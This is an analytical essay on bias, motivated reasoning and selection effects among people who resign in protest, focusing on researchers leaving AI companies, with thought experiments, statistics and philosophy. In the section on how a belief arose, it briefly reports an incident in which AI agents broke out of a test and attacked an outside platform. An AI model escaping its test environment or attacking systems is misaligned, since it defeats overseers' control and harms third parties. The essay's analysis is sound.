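# Self-serving bias and motivated reasoning among people who resign in protest

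## What it means to resign in protest, and what would count as bias

To resign in protest is to leave a post because of what the organisation does, and to say so publicly. Ministers have done it over wars, and engineers over the safety of what their firms were building. Since 2024 such resignations have become familiar at the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, as researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and said publicly that their employers were taking unjustifiable risks. Others with much the same fears stay, usually hoping to make the work safer from within. Critics often accuse those who stay of deceiving themselves about their influence, since the belief lets them keep both the job and a good conscience. Those who resign face this accusation less often, though they too have a motive to believe they chose rightly, having given up a job. It is an open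 question whether they are any less prone to bias, and hardly any studies have tested this on them directly.

A *leaver* is an insider who resigns over a serious objection, and a *stayer* is one who shares the objection but remains. Leavers and stayers can hold very similar views. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of “gambling with our lives”. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of the post. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science, the research on making AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Someone can agree with Coxon about the danger but disagree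 about what an employee should do.

The standard vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or state, which are exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up to try to put things right). Loyalty affects the choice, because attached members will push for change before leaving. Exit can also weaken voice when the most valuable members leave. Public Books' *Listen Closely* gives General Mattis's resignation from Donald Trump's cabinet as a modern example of exit, but a resignation in protest combines exit and voice. Hirschman's pure case of exit is the settler who sails for America and soon stops caring about the community he came from. Hirschman noticed that people who make their exit spectacular come closer to voice, and protest resigners belong with them. Also unlike the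 settler, someone who leaves an AI laboratory for fear of a catastrophe is no safer after leaving.

### What separates a protest from other exits

Many people make a quiet departure from an employer they have come to distrust, either saying nothing about the distrust or giving some other reason for leaving. City Ethics, an organisation concerned with local government, calls what is missing in these cases “voice after exit”, and judges that without it a resignation has little or no effect on a poor ethical climate. The political scientist Jennet Kirkpatrick calls defiant leaving “resistant exit”. In ASU Now's *Political exits on the rise* (2018), she defended it as a way of rallying opposition, but granted that people who resign give up inside influence and that someone else can replace them.

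Press lists of departures tend to mix resignations in protest with other exits. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped four exits from one week of February 2026 as “loud quitting”. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI had published objections. The other two were co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI who posted friendly farewells, and whom Musk seemed to claim he had pushed out. Under the definition used here, only Sharma and Hitzig resigned in protest. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* listed among researchers “walking away” two men whom OpenAI had fired over an alleged leak, though reports disagree about the circumstances. A dismissed employee may hold the same objection as someone who resigned, but the employer made the decision. The employee never had to judge whether leaving was worth what he would lose, so he has no such judgement to justify afterwards.

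Whistleblowers disclose evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not they leave the organization. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a 1985 definition by the researchers Near and Miceli, which covers disclosure by “organizational members (former or current)” to anyone who may be able to act on it. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* adds that the whistleblower intends to stop the wrong. Someone can resign in protest without disclosing new evidence or intending to stop the wrong. Hitzig, for example, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which was already publicly known. Studies of whistleblowers' motives therefore describe a related but different group, and applying their findings to people who resign in protest is an extrapolation.

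People can resign in protest without hostility, and they can wait before explaining why. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, left during a dispute over the company's deal with the Pentagon. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*, she expressed “deep respect” for its chief executive, Sam Altman, and for the team. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 and waited about three months before explaining himself. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that the company's existence made the world better off. David Robinson, of OpenAI's safety team, by contrast, gave his reasons at once in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

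The main current cases are these, with each person's reason as he or she gave it or as the press reported it:

| Name | Employer and role | Date | Stated reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-lead of the team on controlling future systems | 2024 | Safety had “taken a backseat to shiny products” | NDTV |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance and alignment researcher | 2024 | Lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage superintelligent systems | NDTV |
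| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | February 2026 | A world in peril from several crises at once; pressure to set aside what matters most | Tech Brew |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research scientist | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT, and the incentive it creates for the company to override its own rules | Tech Brew |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, head of robotics | 2026 | Lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than it got | Gizmodo |
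| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, researcher on model training | September 2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly in the race to self-improving superintelligence | Nolan |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, lead on transparency in the safety team | October 2026 | The company rushes from launch to launch without the care that the risks demand | Constantin |

### Self-serving bias, motivated reasoning and self-justification

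Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge causes, fairness or one's own merit in ways that flatter or benefit oneself. For example, a student might attribute a good mark to ability and a bad one to an unfair exam. Similarly, suppose a researcher resigns from a laboratory in protest, and a month later the laboratory tightens its testing rules. She credits her resignation, but if the rules had stayed loose, she would have blamed stubborn managers, so nothing the laboratory did could have convinced her that her resignation had little effect.

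Motivated reasoning is a broader notion, and its standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only as far as they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want and combine what they find, without realizing that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. In her everyday example, a person who wants to believe that he will do well academically recalls more of his past successes than of his failures, and perhaps works out a theory of why someone with his personality is bound to succeed. He doesn't invent evidence, and he gives up the belief if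 the evidence against it is strong enough.

An engineer who is worn out and longs to leave might search three years of messages for safety promises her employer broke, and find several, without looking for the promises it kept. Motivated reasoning can equally favour staying, and the clearest first-hand report from the AI laboratories is of that kind. Zarkesh wrote that he did not fully appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic. He explained that people whose identity rests on altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and that a bias is hard to see when colleagues share it. He wrote this after leaving, however, so he has an interest in seeing his reasons for staying as the biased ones.

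In self-justification, a person first acts and then changes beliefs or memories so that the act looks right. Psychologists usually trace this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. Hirschman described an ordinary case, the emigrant who has broken many ties to leave and then feels a strong compulsion to like the new country. He comes to see the old country as more abominable than he did before and the new one as the greatest on earth. A researcher who has forfeited shares, colleagues and a field of work could likewise come to see the old laboratory as worse. This is an analogy, and Hirschman was commenting on American history and offered no measurements.

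All three ideas face an old objection. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s said people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. An engineer who already thought the industry reckless before joining a laboratory will see a postponed safety test as reckless, and so will a colleague who only wants an excuse to leave. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats this problem as still unsolved, because what people want to be true is mostly also what they believe, so the same behaviour fits both explanations. The paper adds that nobody can call a judgement biased without some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. This second point is more useful for protest resignations, because a charge of bias can then be checked against a standard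 instead of remaining a remark about someone's character.

### Three charges and the benchmark for each

Critics say that people who resign in protest overestimate how much their exit signals, and so how much it will achieve. They also say that these people leave to avoid personal complicity and later tell the story in a way that vindicates them.

To test whether people who resign in protest overestimate the effect of resigning, a researcher would compare the influence they forecast with the influence they had. One failed resignation isn't enough to show bias. If twenty people each gave their resignation a one-in-ten chance of changing company policy and two succeeded, their forecasts were accurate even though eighteen resignations failed. If they had instead put the chance at one in two on average, the same two successes would leave a gap of 40 percentage points between forecast and result.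 Even that gap might reflect a common error about resignations in general. It would be evidence of self-serving bias only if they rated their own resignations higher than disinterested people with the same information did.

It is hard to compare the influence people expected their resignations to have with the influence they actually had. Few people write down a forecast before they leave. Coxon said in November that he "was very surprised by everything", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). This may mean that he had expected less attention, but the remark came more than two months after he left and is not a record of what he expected in September. Actual influence is also hard to isolate. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in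 the days after his post, but they also say that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown in those same days.

To accuse someone of resigning to keep their hands clean is to say they wanted no part in a wrong, whether or not their refusal would prevent it. Wanting that is not a bias. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over a Pentagon contract, after he had reportedly gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* quotes him as writing, “I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience.” This is a moral claim rather than a forecast, and a person can mean it while knowing that the contract will go ahead.

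People who resign in protest would be biased if their factual beliefs followed their moral verdict instead of the evidence. Someone who decides that working at a laboratory is wrong may also conclude that its safety research is worthless and that stayers never change anything. These are factual claims, and the moral verdict does not support them. The test is whether she revises them in response to evidence, for example by raising her estimate of what staying can do when shown a case in which stayers got a dangerous release postponed. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that measured the effects of beliefs and wishes separately. It asked participants what they believed about a policy and which outcome they wanted, then had them grade the methods of a fictitious study, with its results hidden from some of them. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias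 in the grades. Those participants were judging policies, and a comparable experiment on leavers would have to begin before they had made up their minds.

A researcher could compare the leaver's later account with records from the time, such as the resignation letter, messages to colleagues, and minutes of the meeting at which the leaver objected or failed to. Bias would show as changes that flatter the leaver, such as a vague unease being retold as a precise warning after the events it supposedly predicted. General research gives mixed grounds for expecting this. Kunda counted hindsight bias, the sense after an event that one saw it coming, among the errors that have persisted despite attempts to make people more accurate. But Hutmacher and colleagues report that people's tendency to better remember information that fits their views is small on average and varies a good deal between studies.

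Changing one's mind after resigning is also different from misreporting what one believed at the time. Zarkesh says that some of his reservations hardened in the three months after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Either learning or self-justification would produce that change. But he says it happened after his exit, and his account would fail the test if it moved the later conviction back to the day he resigned.

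### How a belief arose and whether it is true

Someone who resigned in protest and failed one of these tests could still be right about her employer. A homeowner who wants a new kitchen may talk himself into believing that the old wiring is dangerous, but his wish isn't evidence about the wiring, which may in fact be dangerous. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

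Bias does still weaken a belief as evidence. If the homeowner would have called the wiring dangerous whatever its condition, his saying so is no evidence, and the listener has to check the wiring. With a biased leaver, one would likewise discount the conviction and rely on what doesn't depend on it, such as documents, incidents that others have confirmed, and arguments that a stranger can follow. Turner told NDTV that researchers who quit are “saying there's smoke because there's smoke”. He meant the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research have examined that attack, so a reader can accept that it happened without judging Turner's motives. The reader has to rely more on his judgement about how much the attack implies about the future.

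Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to NDTV. Giving up money this way is good evidence that a person believes what he says. It is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, because people have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs. Similarly, liking the salary may have led a researcher who stays to persuade herself that she does more good inside the laboratory, but she may still be right.

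## Who leaves, and why their estimates run high

People who resign because they think their employer's work is dangerous will tend to overestimate the danger, even if each of them judged it honestly. Honest estimates contain errors, and people who err on the high side are more likely to leave. This is a selection effect, because it comes from who leaves rather than from how they reason. A critic who found that leavers' estimates were too high would have to subtract this effect before blaming self-deception for the rest.

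### How a threshold selects the highest estimates

In a hypothetical laboratory, the work carries a 30 percent chance of a serious accident. The researchers don't know that figure, so each makes an honest estimate. Their estimates are normally distributed around 30 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 20 and 40. All the researchers consider a risk above 40 percent a reason to resign, and the roughly 16 percent whose estimates exceed that leave. The leavers' estimates average 45 percent and the stayers' 27, although nobody was hoping for a high or low answer.

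Suppose each researcher's estimate is the true danger plus an error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold for leaving exceeds the true danger by t, a researcher leaves when her error is greater than t. The leavers' average error is then φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)) and the stayers' is −φ(t) / Φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t.

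| Threshold (t) | Share who leave | Leavers' average error | Stayers' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | +0.29 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | +1.53 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 2% | +2.37 | −0.06 |

In the imaginary laboratory, one unit is 10 percentage points, and the threshold of 40 percent corresponds to t = 1. Suppose the researchers would have to give up more to leave, perhaps by forfeiting shares, and will resign only over a risk above 50 percent, which raises t to 2. Only about one researcher in 44 leaves, but the leavers now overestimate the danger by 24 points on average, while the stayers as a group are almost exactly right. So the leavers' average error grows as leaving becomes rarer and requires a larger sacrifice. A large sacrifice may convince outsiders that a leaver is sincere, but it also means that she would have left only if her estimate was very high.

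The top row of the table describes a laboratory where the true risk exceeds the staff's threshold for leaving. If the true risk were 50 percent and the threshold still 40, most of the staff would leave with estimates close to the truth, and the few who stayed would underestimate the risk by 15 points. The smaller group always errs more. Few people resign in protest, but this doesn't show that the stayers are nearly right, because people can also stay while believing the danger is high. Evan Hubinger, for one, stays at Anthropic despite his high estimate.

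A potential leaver must estimate how much she could change by staying, as well as how great the danger is. A low estimate of what she could change also makes her more likely to leave. By the same reasoning, leavers will on average underestimate what they could have achieved inside, and stayers will overestimate it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A similar effect appears wherever several people can each take an action alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants to act only if acting would serve the common good. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error, and the action goes ahead if even one estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person will wrongly act about 16 percent of the time, but the chance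 that at least one of four people will do so is about half. Bostrom and his coauthors compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's worth. The effect can occur even when nobody is self-interested and the individual estimates are unbiased.

Suppose 100 researchers at a laboratory independently estimate a danger, with normally distributed errors centered on zero, and each resigns if their estimate is more than two standard deviations above the true danger. The chance that at least one resigns is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90 percent. Someone at a large laboratory could therefore resign in alarm even if the danger did not warrant it.

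The unilateralist's curse is worst when one person's act settles the matter for everyone. It applies less to resigning, because a single researcher who quits seldom stops a project. It applies more to publishing an accusation, because one person can do it against the judgement of all her colleagues and nobody can fully take it back. It also applies to starting a dangerous project. If twenty groups could build a risky technology and nineteen decline, the one that goes ahead is probably the one that most underestimated the risk.

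Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat, which had been his reason for starting, and he left the Manhattan Project.

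The curse matters less when mistakes are caught after someone acts. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that institutions often catch individual errors. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. The same could be said of an engineer's mistaken alarm if a competent inspector will check it. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he counts future AI as all three. There is little past data on rare catastrophes, so people have to rely on models, and their conclusions differ widely. Wider disagreement makes the leavers' error larger. If the estimates in the imaginary laboratory had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, and the threshold were still 40 percent,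 the leavers would overestimate the danger by 23 points on average instead of 15.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person about to act alone can try to correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what she would believe if her estimate were the most extreme in the group. In one of their examples, where the errors are as large as the real variation in value, the best policy in a group of two is for each person to act only if her estimate of the value exceeds 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. By the same reasoning, a researcher thinking of resigning would demand stronger evidence the more colleagues had looked at the same danger and stayed.

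Daniel Ellsberg's case is a problem for this advice. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought nobody should leak them, and if he had deferred to those people, the public would not have learned what he knew. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the relevant group might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak. They also acknowledge that other pressures may already hold people back too much, in which case more caution would make things worse.

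*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on a discussion forum, makes this last point its main argument. It lists conformity, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters among the things that already discourage people from acting alone, and all of these are present in a workplace. If they keep many alarmed researchers from resigning, then someone considering resignation who lowers her own estimate because her colleagues have stayed is mistaking their fear of the consequences for evidence of safety. One commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A potential leaver could do this by keeping her own estimate and asking trusted colleagues what they really think before she resigns.

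### When the leaver knows more

The threshold model assumes that every disagreement about the danger is error. But a researcher may give a higher estimate than her colleagues because she has read an incident report that they haven't, in which case her estimate may be the most accurate.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, model forecasts that differ only because forecasters use different information. They assume that each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that when she says 45 percent, the event happens 45 percent of the time. Selecting high forecasts then doesn't select errors, because her forecasts of 40 percent or more, for example, are still right on average.

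They also prove that better-informed forecasters give more varied forecasts. Someone who knows only that 30 percent of laboratories have accidents will give every laboratory a 30 percent chance, while someone who has seen the test results might give one laboratory 5 percent and another 60 percent. So the more extreme estimate can come from the person who knows more, whereas in the threshold model an extreme estimate is just a sign of error.

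Satopää and colleagues tested their framework on forecasts of political events and on 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. In both cases, combining the estimates as if they reflected different information was more accurate than combining them as if they reflected random error. The students had all seen the same photographs, so their information differed only in what each noticed or used. Two engineers who have read the same safety report could differ in this way too. However, these forecasters had no careers at stake. The results also can't show that leavers are unbiased, because the method assumes unbiased forecasters and removes any bias from the forecasts before combining them.

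Real disagreements probably reflect both information and noise. Suppose that each accounts for half of the variance in researchers' estimates, and that the general view beforehand put the danger at 30 percent. If a researcher who resigns puts it at 54 percent, an outsider with no other information should move halfway, to 42 percent. The outsider could improve on this by finding out why she disagrees with her colleagues. If they raise their own estimates after she shows them what she has seen, she knew something they didn't. If they had already studied the same evidence closely and still think the danger is smaller, error becomes a more likely explanation, though the error may be theirs rather than hers.

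### Who joined in the first place

People who think a laboratory's work is wrong mostly don't apply for jobs there, so those colleagues are not a neutral standard. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem with holding a vote among everyone able to carry out a project. Some people never developed the ability to carry it out only because they thought it was a bad idea, so leaving them out skews the vote in the project's favour.

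Suppose estimates across the field scatter around the true 30 percent as before, but only people who put the risk below 30 take jobs at the laboratory. The recruits' estimates will average 22. If one of them raises her estimate to 32 after a year inside, she will be ten points above her colleagues' average but only two points above the truth. Anyone who compared her with her colleagues would think she was an alarmist. If the most worried people then leave, the average among those who remain falls further.

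Hiring at the AI companies may select for people who accept the company's argument that it is better for careful people to be building these systems, rather than for people who think the danger is low. Some safety researchers join because they think the danger is great. They could see the danger clearly and still overestimate the good they do by being there. Their agreement with one another would also be weak evidence that they are right, since they all accepted the argument before they arrived. A commenter on the forum post said something similar about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. The commenter thought most members had joined because they already had similar ideas of the common good.

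### Whether leavers are unusually moral

The discussion so far has assumed that leavers differ from stayers only in their estimates. They may also have more demanding consciences or more courage. Hardly anyone has tested this on people who resigned in protest, but psychologists have studied people who refuse or report unethical requests.

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, recruited 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern experimenter told each student about a study in Rome that had kept six people in complete isolation. He said that all six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had carried on when two asked to stop. He wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write a message persuading friends to take part. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb",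 and leave out the harmful effects. He then left the participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research committee.

The students behaved very differently from how a separate group of 138, who had only read a description of the experiment, predicted that they themselves or an average student would behave:

| | What participants did | What others predicted for themselves | What others predicted for the average student |
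|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

Outsiders who feel sure that they would have resigned from a dangerous laboratory may be making the same mistake.

The participants who refused or reported did not differ significantly from those who complied on any of six broad personality traits, including one covering honesty and humility. Nor did they differ in how much weight they gave to other people's gains compared with their own. This is weak evidence that defiant people have ordinary characters, because only 21 students refused and 14 reported. Bocchiaro and colleagues say that a sample of more than 250 could have detected differences more sensitively. Their results can rule out only differences large enough to show in groups of this size.

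Circumstances seem to matter a good deal. *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial. Only 30 percent followed the commands, and most refused at some point. In workplaces, research by Marcia Miceli and colleagues (2012), summarised in The Psychologist, suggests that whether employees speak up depends on whether they think they have enough evidence, whether they feel they have any leverage and how co-workers react. An engineer might speak up because her colleagues took her worries seriously, while an equally conscientious one in the next team keeps quiet.

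The Amsterdam experiment also suggests that people who go along with something may not approve of it. Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had first written the message recommending it to their friends. If a company's staff behave at all like this, some of those who stay will think the work is as dangerous as the leavers do. But the students were deciding about one message in a session of about 40 minutes, for €7 or course credit, and none of them was risking a career. The closest equivalent to resigning in protest was openly refusing to write the message and also reporting the study, and only five students did both.

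Evidence from real workplaces is mostly about whistleblowers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) coded the motives in 30 cases sampled at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons. At least 33 percent appeared to hold a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Most had, or may have had, more than one motive. Only 7 percent were clearly moved by morality alone, but the true share could be as high as 37 percent because evidence about other motives was often missing.

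Whistleblowers have an interest in describing their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet. They don't think self-report explains the high share of whistleblowers with moral motives. They are more cautious about the sample, which is small, favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. A whistleblower with a plainly selfish motive may be less likely to become famous, which would push that share up.

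Even if the 87 percent figure is accurate, it can't show that whistleblowers are more moral than their colleagues, because there is no corresponding figure for those who stayed silent, many of whom may have been just as troubled. At least 77 percent of the whistleblowers were still employed when they spoke up, so most had not left.

### Grievance alongside principle

The grudges in that sample suggest that moral objections and personal grievances often occur together, and research on ordinary resignations somewhat supports this. Anthony Klotz and Mark Bolino surveyed 53 students and 423 other people about how they had left a job, and found seven styles of resigning, as Fradera (2016) reports in *Bridge Burning and the six other ways to quit your job*. About 10 percent burned bridges, insulting the boss or otherwise doing damage on the way out, and another 4 percent quit on impulse. Both groups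 reported more abuse from their supervisors and more unfair treatment than people who left more gracefully. An Oregon State University press release about the research described resigning as a chance for someone who feels badly treated to “even the score”.

Most of these people were not protesting about anything of public importance, so applying the result to people who resign in protest is again an extrapolation. Klotz did see a connection, and his dissertation, *Is Breaking Up Hard to Do?* (2013), opens with Greg Smith, who announced his resignation from Goldman Sachs in a newspaper article condemning how the bank treated its customers. Smith clearly resigned in protest, but the survey is not evidence that he had a personal grievance. The survey also relied on what people said after leaving, and those who left in anger may remember their supervisors as worse than they really were.

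If a leaver has a grievance, it may have resulted from raising the objection. Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of Beri and Baker's cases. An engineer who reports a safety problem and then loses her project has been treated unfairly, and that treatment is also evidence of how her employer handles warnings. To tell whether the grievance came first, one would need to know what she said about the danger before she fell out with her manager.

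A grievance can also affect how far a leaver's estimate is likely to be wrong. It might distort her judgement, so that she sees more danger than she would have if her manager had treated her well. But it also gives her another reason to go, so she will resign at a lower estimate of the danger than a contented colleague would. If it lowered her threshold in the imaginary laboratory from 50 percent to 40, the expected error from selection alone would fall from 24 points to 15. A contented researcher is more credible about her motives, but her estimate is more prone to selection error because only a very high estimate would make her leave.

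## Leaving in order to keep one's hands clean

The researchers in the imaginary laboratory all resigned because of an estimate of either how great the danger was or how little they could do about it. Some people need no such estimate to resign. They think the work is wrong and won't do it, even if someone else takes over and nothing changes. Critics accuse them of caring more about their own innocence than about the people they might have protected by staying. That is a moral criticism, and someone could deserve it without being wrong about any facts.

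### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case in philosophy is a thought experiment in Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* about George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't too keen on it himself, but he points out that if George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job.

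Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer, and he also questioned how utilitarians reach it. Their reasoning leaves out an idea that matters to many people, that each person has a special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others do.

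In Williams's second example, Jim can save nineteen people by shooting one himself. If he refuses, Pedro will shoot all twenty. The victims' relatives could then truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths, but Williams denies that Jim would have made them happen. Jim's refusal would only leave Pedro free to carry out his own intentions. Similarly, an engineer who resigns doesn't build what her replacement builds, even if she knew he would build it.

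The older chemist's argument is common in AI. Jacob Coxon described a version of it in his resignation post, which appears in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. A researcher who accepts this argument would take the job George was offered, but even one who rejects it may agree that her replacement will be less careful than she was.

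Williams thought calling George merely squeamish would not show that his objection is mistaken. If George's discomfort were only an unpleasant feeling, it would count for little against the harm a keener chemist might do. But he feels it because he thinks the work is wrong. At most, the accusation could make him ask how seriously he holds that view.

People who leave real jobs know much less than George does. Williams assumed what he later called a reliable choice, in which refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to the worse outcome. A researcher who leaves an AI laboratory can't be that sure. Her replacement might be reckless or more careful than she was, or the post might stay empty for six months. Since she has to guess, she has some freedom to guess in a way that makes her choice easier.

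### Concern for integrity and concern for self-image

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams asked when it is fair to accuse someone like George of having "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue", a phrase he took from Jonathan Glover. He answered that the accusation concerns a particular motive. A generous person thinks about what someone else needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and takes pleasure in having expressed it. Williams compared a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan.

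Refusing to do what would have the best results isn't enough to make someone self-indulgent in this sense. Williams imagined a man who dies bravely doing what he takes to be his duty in a project that does more harm than good. The man may be rash or foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent, and Williams suggested that this may be partly because he sacrifices his own life. It also isn't self-indulgent to ask what a generous person would do and then do it. Williams found that an odd way to think, but the person asking is looking to an ideal rather than admiring himself.

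Suppose two engineers resign from a company over a flaw in its braking software. Each could write down everything she knows about the flaw in a memo that a colleague who stayed would send under the colleague's own name. Each could also publish an essay about why she left. Both think the memo would do more to get the brakes fixed, but only the first engineer writes it, while the second spends her time on the essay. The second is closer to what Williams had in mind, although both refused to go on with the work and gave up their jobs.

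People who stay can be self-indulgent too, since wanting to be the person willing to get their hands dirty can be a form of vanity, just as wanting to keep them clean can. Williams gave the example of a man who abandons somebody who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare, and who seems to care less about other people than about himself caring about them. He has "an image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian". A researcher who stays at a laboratory she thinks dangerous might similarly enjoy seeing herself as one of the few mature people there, tough enough to do distasteful work for everyone's benefit.

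Williams added that it is hard to tell which motive is at work, in someone else or in oneself. The difference may not matter much for the question of bias. The engineer who preferred the essay knew that the memo would do more good. She had a worse motive than her colleague but an equally accurate belief about the brakes.

### Leaving without expecting to change anything

Suppose a tennis club votes to exclude Jewish members. A member who voted against the rule resigns, knowing that the rule will stand and that the club has a long waiting list. If a friend tells her that her resignation achieved nothing, she can agree and still think she was right to go, because the club acts in its members' name and she doesn't want it to act in hers. Her reasons don't include a prediction about the effects of resigning that could turn out to be wrong.

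Many people who resign in protest do so to keep their hands clean. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, collected more than a hundred resignations in protest from Donald Trump's first administration and read the letters and newspaper articles in which officials explained their decisions. She found that officials mainly resigned to avoid taking part in something, to dissociate themselves from it, or because they had concluded that staying was futile. Only the last reason depends on a belief about what staying would achieve.

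| Purpose | Example from Clark | What the leaver needs to believe about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid taking part | The senior American diplomat in Beijing, who would have had to deliver formal notice that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement | Nothing, since a colleague could deliver the notice |
| Dissociate | Bob Iger of Disney, who left a presidential advisory council over the same decision, although he would have had no part in carrying it out | Nothing, or at most that staying would look like approval |
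| Acknowledge futility | Six members of the presidential council on HIV/AIDS, who thought the administration wasn't listening | That they would be "more effective from the outside" |

Clark thought that most of the resignations arguably belonged in the same category as Iger's. She borrowed an argument for them from the legal scholar David Luban, who warned that consorting with wrongdoers looks like approving of what they do and can influence other people. This gives dissociation a practical purpose, but it also adds a claim about how staying affects others, which could be false. Someone who says "if I stay, others will think this is acceptable" claims more than someone who says "I don't want any part of this", because they are predicting how other people will react.

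The case for dissociating gets weaker as a person's influence grows. If the tennis player was the one member who could have persuaded the club to reverse its vote the following year, people remain excluded because she wanted a clean conscience. The same applies to an engineer whose signature the company needs to release a product. Selection already makes leavers likely to underestimate what they could have achieved inside, so some will give up a good deal without realizing it. Williams also distinguished political office from cases like George's, because citizens rely on a politician to get certain results for them. Unlike George, who owes the weapons laboratory nothing, an official who resigns from a health agency may be leaving patients who were counting on her.

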